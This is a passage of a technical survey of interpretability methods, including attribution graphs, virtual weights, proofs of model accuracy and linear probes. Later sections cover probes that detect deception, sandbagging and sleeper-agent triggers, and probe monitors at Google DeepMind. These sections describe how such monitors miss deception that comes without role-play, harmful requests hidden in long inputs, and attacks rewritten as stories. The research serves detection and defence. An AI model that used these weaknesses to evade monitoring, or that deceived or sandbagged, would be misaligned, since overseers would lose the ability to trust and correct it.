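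To study a particular prompt, they correct the imitation. They add back whatever error the transcoder makes at each layer, and they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on this prompt. It is also simple enough that the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

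$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection. The features and their contributions make up an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the parts that matter most for the output, then test it by suppressing features in the original model.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has parallel paths. One path computes the last digit, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Others estimate the rough size of the sum, and together the paths give 95. When the researchers inhibited the features for a first number ending in 6, the model's answer changed to 98, with high confidence. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if separate paths produce the two digits.

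This is far more detailed than a list of important inputs, but it is still a local explanation. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. When they disturbed the original and corrected models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Freezing attention also hides some of the most interesting steps. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the model's answer, "B", to a feature for the token that follows "(B)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

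Their most worrying example for forecasting is a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was transcoder error, and the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. The prompt, they point out, is unlike the text they trained the transcoder on, and the same may well be true of other dangerous inputs.

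### Weights that hold for every prompt

The transcoder also offers something more general. Feature $s$ writes certain directions into the residual stream and feature $t$ reads a certain direction from it. The overlap between them is the same on every prompt:

$$V_{st}=\Bigl\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\ W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\Bigr\rangle$$

The sum runs over the layers between the two features. These "virtual weights" cover only direct connections and exclude those that pass through attention. A complete and readable table of them would still be a large step towards global understanding.

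Most of the table is hard to read because of interference. In the example with three directions in two neurons, the overlap between any two directions is −0.5. A later feature that reads the first direction therefore receives −0.5 for every unit of the second, even if the two concepts are unrelated. A real model packs millions of features into a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games led to features with no clear relation to games.

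Giving more weight to pairs of features that are active together on real text let many more connections in the table make sense, but it also made the table depend on the data. The weighting removes a connection between two features that never occur together in familiar text, as if it were noise, although an unusual input might activate both.

Addition was an exception because the domain was small enough for the researchers to check every case and turn a local finding into a global one. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were readable and fit a general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for numbers ending in 5.

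*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured the problem in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters (learned weights). One of the model's tasks was to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The strongest direct connection from the fragment "IN" favours "utions" as the next fragment, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection only makes predictions worse, and other parts of the model outweigh it.

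The full description of the model contains about 331 million virtual weights. Turner and colleagues ranked them by their effect on the model's output and removed the weakest 70%, which raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats, compared with a final training error of about 3.33. But about 100 million weights remain, more than thirty times the number of parameters in the original model. About half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, so better filtering is unlikely to reduce the number much further. Turner and colleagues suspect that the same model would look sparser if it were described in better units.

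Other researchers look for those units in the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

The method learns pieces so that only a few are needed on any given input. An adversarial procedure tests this by searching for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose partial removal changes the output most. If the output still barely changes, the remaining pieces are a good candidate for what the network uses on that input. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, traced how it closes brackets and chooses gendered pronouns, and manually edited the part involved in predicting emotions. A few months later, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026),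 in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, which is more than a hundred times larger. They tied each piece to the activation features it reads or writes, and used the pieces to recover the mechanisms behind a circuit known from earlier work.

Unlike transcoder features, these pieces add up to the network's actual weights, apart from a remainder that the method also tracks, so the decomposition can't compute a different function from the network on strange inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues cite the difficulty of predicting behaviour on a new kind of data as one reason for moving away from activation-based methods. But their training still uses examples from a text collection to determine which pieces are necessary, and people still label the pieces by looking at examples, so descriptions of what the weights do remain partly empirical even though the weights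 themselves are global.

### When a feature's meaning is not global

A label such as "names of games" may fit only the dataset it came from, even though it sounds like a claim about all inputs. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave an early warning of this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They picked a neuron in the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and collected the sentences that activated it most. The sentences shared an obvious theme, but when they repeated the search in another dataset, the same neuron appeared to have a different meaning. Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion. One cause was that each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and the paper recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets.

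Sparse features have not removed the difficulty. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features from examples in ordinary text, they mistook the "6 + 9" feature for a feature representing any sum ending in 5. The two labels agree when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, but disagree on 7 + 8. They found the mistake because they could run every sum. They note that no such check exists for the many subtly different features related to refusing requests.

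The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in these starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its direction was closely aligned with its match's in both the encoder and the decoder. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. They also trained nine autoencoders on a much smaller model, and about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

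The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Each autoencoder therefore misses real patterns that another would find. An auditor who finds no feature related to deception in one dictionary might still find one in another. Older autoencoders with the penalty described above agreed more than newer ones that keep only the strongest few features. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes an autoencoder's functional behaviour from the reproducibility of its features, and reports that a good fit does not guarantee stable features.

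Two decompositions of a network can disagree and still both be useful for prediction. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a six-part toy network whose output always equals its second input. One circuit is a single part that passes on that input. Another gives the same result by combining two different parts, one that passes on the first input and one that detects whether the inputs differ. Each circuit predicts the network perfectly, though they share no parts. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, and reject only the idea that the autoencoder lists the features the model "truly" uses.

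A description may also fail to carry over to a later stage of training or to another training run. Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for simple tasks through the training of language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that performed a given role changed during training, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A claim about a particular head can therefore become false later in training even if a claim about the algorithm remains true. Networks trained on the same task can also learn different algorithms. For example, small transformers that add numbers on a clock face learn one of two known algorithms, depending on how their attention works.

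### Proofs as a yardstick

If labels and examples can mislead, researchers need a stricter test of whether they understand a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose one in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Running a model on every possible input proves how accurate it is without any understanding of how it works, but this takes a very long calculation. Someone who understands how the model works should be able to prove nearly the same result with much less computation.

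Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest number in a list of four, each between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million such lists, and the models got 99.92% of them right on average. In the weights, the researchers found a simple method: the model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. In the list 20, 19, 19, 19, the 20 gets about 53% of the attention, and with larger gaps the largest number gets nearly all of it. The same account fitted all 151 models.

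| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Use the division into separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every group of three numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |

The proof with $2^{25}$ operations relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler lists, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists that mix them. This makes the calculation about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Even shorter proofs rely on more of the account of how the model works, and they guarantee much lower accuracy, in some variants almost zero.

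The obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. The simple account leaves out small, apparently random differences between the real weights and the ideal ones. In the real model these differences mostly cancel out, but a proof that doesn't calculate how they combine has to allow for the worst case. For example, a hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in size, but could add up to 100. In one part of the model, simplifying four matrices separately gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Gross and colleagues suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation.

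A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that an interpretation is wrong, and a strong one can still leave some safety questions open. For example, a guarantee of 95.3% allows for mistakes on nearly 790,000 lists without identifying them, though the same approach could in principle use a score that counts only dangerous errors.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) have since extended the approach in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, which studies transformers that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had checked what the MLP layer does by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in effect computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, so the layer approximates an integral with a known value. This let them put an upper bound on the layer's error across all inputs, using a calculation that grows only in proportion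 to the number of parameters.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build such a proof automatically for a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. The method uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. The guarantee is still empty for the whole model, but not for individual MLP layers. Much of the difficulty comes from several features acting on the same neuron, with the strongest accounting for only about 30% of the total effect on average. An extra penalty in the crosscoder's training raised that share to 80%, but also raised the reconstruction loss by about 20%.

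Hadad and colleagues use verification software to prove that an image classifier and a candidate circuit give close outputs on every image in a small region around a chosen one. Circuits that standard methods had tested only on samples could fail after tiny changes to the image. As with perfect anchors, the guarantee does not cover inputs outside the region.

### Whether a short description exists

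Perhaps the methods struggle because a large model relies on too many loosely related associations for any account of it to be both accurate and brief enough for a person to understand. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made this objection in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. An older essay, *The limited upside of interpretability*, similarly argues that detailed knowledge of a network's parts may do little to predict what a complex system will do.

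A counting argument gives the objection some support. There are $2^N$ possible networks with $N$ bits of weights, but fewer than $2^{N-k}$ descriptions more than $k$ bits shorter than the weights. If every network computes a different function, fewer than one in a million can have a description more than 20 bits shorter than its weights.

But this argument treats all settings of the weights alike, and training doesn't pick them at random. The networks that find the largest number, for example, do have a short description. It is harder to tell whether language models have one, since their task has no short rule, and the evidence so far leans against it. The readable version of the one-layer model is many times larger than the model itself. Even for addition, which does have a short rule, Claude 3.5 Haiku combines many partial shortcuts instead of following one procedure. Better units might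 make a shorter description possible, but nobody has found them yet.

Forecasting may not need a complete description. Engineers predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and a coarse account of a model might similarly be enough to predict the behaviour that matters. The models that find the largest number are a small example. "It outputs the largest number" is an excellent coarse description, but anyone could get it from the test scores. Inspecting the weights adds a brief and useful prediction. Copying is reliable only for numbers above about 6, so lists made up entirely of smaller numbers, roughly one in 7,000, are a good place to look for mistakes. However, pressure is predictable because the details average out, whereas a rare dangerous behaviour may depend on a detail that a coarse account leaves out.

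The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, drops the requirement that a person should understand the description. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation can be as large and as unreadable as the network. An algorithm would use it to estimate a quantity, such as how often the model's output has a certain property. The aim is to do this at least as well as running the model on random inputs. Because the algorithm produces an estimate and not a proof, it does not have to allow for the worst possible combination of errors.

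ARC has reached this goal for wide networks with random weights. Its method, described in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, estimates their average output more accurately than sampling does, without running the networks. Trained networks are harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC describes three of them in detail, and it fully understands the smallest but not the largest. The reply is therefore coherent, but it is still very far from a method for a frontier model.

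### Training models to be interpretable

Developers could also avoid the problem by training models whose internals are readable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and comes from the company Guide Labs. The team first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a program that labels text with them, then ran the program on over a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). During training, the model learned to predict both the text and these labels.

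The concepts are part of the model's calculation. Just before the output, a module expresses the model's internal state as a sum of known concepts, a channel for anything those concepts don't cover, and a remainder. Each possible token's score is the sum of the contributions from these three parts, so the breakdown is exact and needs no second network to approximate it. A developer can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

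Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, despite the usual worry that such constraints make a model less capable. Developers had trained those other models with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments across a thousandfold range of computation, the concept module made models slightly less capable, and this loss did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied more on them to make each prediction.

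These results weaken the assumption that capable models must be opaque, at least at this size. They do not support post-hoc analysis, because the gain comes from changing the training. Only the last step of the calculation is transparent. The rule that turns concepts into words is the same for every input, so understanding it is a form of global understanding. But the concepts are computed by a large transformer that precedes the module. To predict how Steerling-8B would respond to an unfamiliar request, a developer would still need to know which concepts the request will activate.

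## Linear probes: reading information from activations

Most language models have no built-in list of concepts like Steerling-8B's, but researchers can often read a chosen concept from a model's activations. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. Researchers choose a single property for the probe to detect, such as deception, before training it, whereas they label a sparse autoencoder's features after training the autoencoder.

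### How to train a probe

Researchers start by collecting inputs and labelling each one, say 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. They run the model on every input and record the activations at one layer. The model produces a separate list of activations for each token, so they usually average the lists or keep only the last one. If $h$ is the resulting list of $d$ numbers, the probe's score is

$$s(h)=w\cdot h+b=w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_dh_d+b$$

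The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and $b$ shifts the scores so that a positive score means "deceptive". Training the probe changes only $w$ and $b$, not the model.

Logistic regression is one common way to find the weights. It converts each score into a probability, $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$, and then minimises

$$-\sum_i\bigl[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

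where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong, and the last term keeps the weights small. Difference of means is simpler. It subtracts the average activation of the honest examples from that of the deceptive ones:

$$w=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$$

If the averages are (3, 1) for deceptive examples and (1, 1) for honest ones, the direction is (2, 0), so the second number doesn't affect the probe's output.

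The usual measure is AUROC, often shortened to AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means the probe ranks these pairs wrongly more often than correctly.

People may take a high probe score as evidence that the activations contain the information, that the model uses it, or that the probe will work on new kinds of input. Each claim can be false even when the score is high, and each needs its own check.

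### Checking that the information is present

A sufficiently flexible probe can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a quantity called selectivity. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their control task gives every word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. Because these tags have no linguistic meaning, a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

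A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could have memorised nearly all the tags. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

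One objection to control tasks is that they rest on the assumption that the activations cannot contain the random labels, so any success must come from the probe. But the random tag depends on the word, which the activations do contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probing method scored 74.5% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on real tags, although the paper's other tests suggested that this method relied on the model more than the other methods did. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution but does not prove that the property is absent.

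Researchers can also design control labels to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

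### Checking against untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for the number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They gave the language model BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe on its activations still did better than chance at predicting whether the reviews were positive.

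A linear probe can read information from a random network because the network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it. A word such as "awful" still leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, although training did not put it there and the network hasn't learned to use it.

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with $B$ untrained copies of it. If $k$ of the copies give a probe score at least as high as the trained network's, the p-value is

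$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 20 untrained copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat every copy to pass at the usual 5% threshold. In a test on 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but no layer passed this comparison. Comparing the probes only with guessing would therefore have given a positive result at every layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the untrained copies grew in later layers and a larger sample might have confirmed it.

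Other methods fail in the same way. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a prediction, and Méloux and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which the maps still looked plausible after the network's weights were randomised. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the Pythia language models with randomised weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Another language model described each feature the autoencoders found, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. Features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models.

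In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts, while those in the random models stayed tied to one token or a few. A feature that detects the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe accurately, so it gets a high score even though it reveals nothing about what the network has learned to do.

### Checking that the model uses the information

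To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this with the probe's own direction. They subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

For $h=(3,1)$ and $w=(1,1)$, this subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), which scores zero on the probe if the offset $b$ is zero. Other directions usually carry some of the same information, so the researchers train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the result. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

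With its activations intact, BERT identified the right word about 94% of the time in their main test, in which the word was visible in the input. The results for four of their six properties were:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
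| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing the property affected performance.

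The conclusion that the model doesn't use this information is still too strong. When BERT predicted hidden words, the task it was trained on, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Barez and colleagues also point out that a network may hold the same information in more than one form, so removing one form may not change its behaviour.

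Removing a property can also destroy other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests. The original method has to remove hundreds of directions (738 of BERT's 768 in one case). In two of the three repeats, removing random directions did even more damage than removing the targeted ones, so those repeats give no evidence that the property mattered. Mean projection, a newer method, removes only one direction per class. Removing 45 part-of-speech classes this way lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT therefore relies on parts of speech, but much less than the original method's drop to 14.6% suggested.

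Researchers can also add a probe's direction to the activations instead of removing it, which is called steering. A direction that detects a behaviour well may not produce that behaviour when added. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with directions from deception probes. They asked the model whether an honest transcript was deceptive, and measured how far steering moved its answer on a scale where 1 is the normal gap between its answers for honest and deceptive transcripts. At the strongest setting, the difference-of-means direction moved the answer by 1.53 on transcripts like those in the training data. The logistic-regression direction moved it by only 0.13, although it was the better detector on new data. Neither direction had much effect on how deceptively the model itself replied in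 new scenarios.

### Why a perfect probe can fail on a new case

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the model is deceiving someone and −1 if it isn't, and the second is 1 if the model is playing a role and −1 if it isn't. In the training data, the model deceives people exactly when it is playing a role, so every deceptive example is (1, 1) and every honest example is (−1, −1).

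A probe with weights $(w_1,w_2)$ and no offset gives deceptive examples a score of $w_1+w_2$ and honest examples a score of $-(w_1+w_2)$, so any weights with a positive sum separate the two perfectly. The weights (1, 0) detect deception and (0, 1) detect role-play, but testing on more data of the same kind would not distinguish these probes.

Training nevertheless has to settle on one probe. Logistic regression with a very small penalty approaches the maximum-margin probe, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and this preference is an example of implicit bias. To find that probe, we look for the smallest weights that score every deceptive example at least 1 and every honest one at most −1:

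$$\min\ w_1^2+w_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_1+w_2\ge 1$$

The solution is (½, ½), with a squared length of ½, whereas (1, 0) has a squared length of 1. Difference of means gives (2, 2), which is the same direction. Now consider a model that deceives someone without playing a role. Its activation is (1, −1), and its score is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot(-1)=0$$

The probe is exactly undecided about the case that matters most. Harmless role-play, (−1, 1), also scores zero.

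The probe does worse if the model represents role-play more strongly than deception. If the second number is 3 or −3, the maximum-margin weights are (0.1, 0.3). Deception without role-play is then (1, −3) and scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, almost as low as the honest training examples, which score −1. More training examples of the same two kinds wouldn't help in either version. In the original version, one labelled example of deception without role-play is enough to fix the probe, because it adds the requirement that $w_1-w_2\ge 1$ and the solution becomes (1, 0).

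*Rift* (2026) comes close to this situation with a real model. It trains a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tests it on lies about another, such as science, to see whether the probe detects deception more generally. However, every prompt for a lie used the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest prompt was a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Testing on a different subject can't rule this out, because the prompts for lies still use the same template.

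The ambiguity can also decide whether a probe succeeds or fails completely. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a statement is true, but trained only on data from models following honest instructions. In such data, the true answer is always the instructed answer. When a model is told to lie about a yes-or-no question, the two become opposites, and a probe that tracks the instructed answer will be wrong about the truth even if the model still represents the truth perfectly well. On one version of the prompt, two probes that were both perfect on new honest examples scored 0.986 and 0.080 on the same trials in which the true and instructed answers conflicted.

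### Deception probes on new data

Most of the recent deception probes use a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. The researchers instruct a model to be honest in one conversation and deceptive in another, then insert the same unfinished statement, such as "The blue whale is the", as the model's reply in both. Because the replies are identical, any difference in the activations over their words comes from the instructions, and the probe learns to detect that difference. In the original tests on a 70-billion-parameter model, such probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on several kinds of strategic deception that were not in their training data.

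Later results are less encouraging. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026) tested probes on the model Gemma 2 9B with ten deception datasets, including cases where a model hides its abilities or is under pressure to lie for an employer. The probe with the standard instructions averaged an AUC of 0.689. They then wrote dozens of other pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The best single probe, chosen on a small separate sample, raised the average only to 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each dataset, from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception, raised it to 0.797.

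The larger gain is somewhat inflated, because they picked each dataset's probe after seeing all the probes' scores on it. When they chose a probe using one half of a dataset and tested on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Matching probes to the kind of deception therefore seems to help, but a developer must know in advance which kind to expect. The activations did contain the information needed, since probes trained directly on examples from each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

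Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token to see what determines a probe's performance. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, not the content of a statement. That is a reasonable interpretation of the results, but not the only one. The two classes differ only in their instructions, so a probe will learn whatever those particular instructions change, whether or not it is intent.

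One of their examples looks much like the confusion between deception and role-play. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies correctly rates it as honest.

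Bajwa and Poesio found a similar gap in scores between familiar and unfamiliar data. They built their training set from 306 true facts, each with an honest and a deceptive instruction, and compared five ways of making a probe. Three of the five scored 1.000 on held-out facts. The best score on two new datasets combined was 0.722.

The best probe score was 0.992 on AI Liar but only 0.706 on Roleplaying. The combined score mostly reflects Roleplaying, which has 742 examples to AI Liar's 54. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same question and answer, and only the background information makes the answer a lie. In Roleplaying, the situation stays the same and the answer changes. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the probes did badly on Roleplaying because its structure is further from their training data. Model size may also matter, since Apollo's probe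 scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with a model almost nine times larger.

Their results show that claiming a probe generalises to "new" data can be misleading. AI Liar contains new scenarios, questions and answers, and a developer who tested the probe only on AI Liar would have concluded that the probe worked almost perfectly.

A probe can also work on inputs very different from its training examples. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a probe on examples as simple as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no". These examples contained neither the trigger nor any misbehaviour, yet the probe detected triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues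 attribute this to the trigger changing the activations so much that many different directions would have revealed it. A tendency to misbehave that arises by accident in ordinary training might be much less conspicuous.

### Choosing which directions a probe may use

If the information is present but the probe picks the wrong direction, restricting the directions it can choose from might help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on the Roleplaying dataset and tested them on three others. An ordinary probe scored 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it concealed the trading in a report, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

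Yoo and Skapars then described the activations using the top 100 principal components, which are the directions along which the training data varies most. Probes trained on the new datasets using only these components scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the components contained the information needed for a good probe. They then used labelled examples from each new dataset to search for the most useful components, while still training the probe's weights on Roleplaying alone. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to raise the score to 0.929 on concealment in a report and 0.832 on sandbagging. Most of these were not components that the ordinary probe relied on. Yoo and Skapars conclude that the ordinary probe gives too much weight to surface features of the Roleplaying data.

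The paper also tests a method that needs no labelled examples of the danger, because a developer facing an unknown danger has none. For each component, a language model read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to hold in other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components scored 0.881 on concealment in a report, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search that used labels. On sandbagging, the dataset least like the training data, it scored 0.662 and closed only 25% of the gap.

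The remedy works only if the training data contains some examples in which deception occurs without its usual companions, or they occur without deception. In the two-number example, all the variation lies along the direction (1, 1), so only one principal component has any variation and there is no other to choose. Yoo and Skapars also tested only one model and one training dataset, and they did not check the language model's interpretations of the components by intervening on them.

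### Probes as monitors

Many uses of probes don't require global understanding. Barez and colleagues note that a safety filter needs to detect a danger, not explain it. A developer can run a probe on every request and intervene whenever the score is too high. This works as long as the probe is usually right, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Google DeepMind. Its probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. A second language model could check each request instead, but that can double the cost of serving the user. Gemini computes its activations anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the second model.

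Very long inputs were the main difficulty. A standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request surrounded by harmless code can have almost no effect on the result. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is about −0.999. The team's selected probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer linear. It then takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

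| Detector | False alarms on ordinary short requests | Missed attacks in long inputs | Missed attacks rewritten as stories | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. If one request in 100,000 were an attack, a million requests would contain about ten attacks, and the selected probe would raise roughly 7,000 false alarms. A developer can reduce false alarms by using the probe alone for clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to a language model. One such combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in these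 comparisons is large. Google has since started using probes based on this work with Gemini.

This is good evidence that probes can be useful without a full account of the model. It doesn't show that they can forecast behaviour, because a probe needs activations, and a model produces those only when it has an input. A monitor can run the probe on a dangerous request when it arrives, but before release a developer can run it only on requests that someone has already thought of. The scores then describe the model's state only on those requests.

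Google's probes also detect what a user is asking for rather than a tendency of the model. Security experts know what requests for help with cyberattacks look like and could write thousands of them as training data. There may be no known examples of a tendency that training produced unintentionally, and the deception results suggest how unreliable a probe trained on the wrong kind of examples can be.

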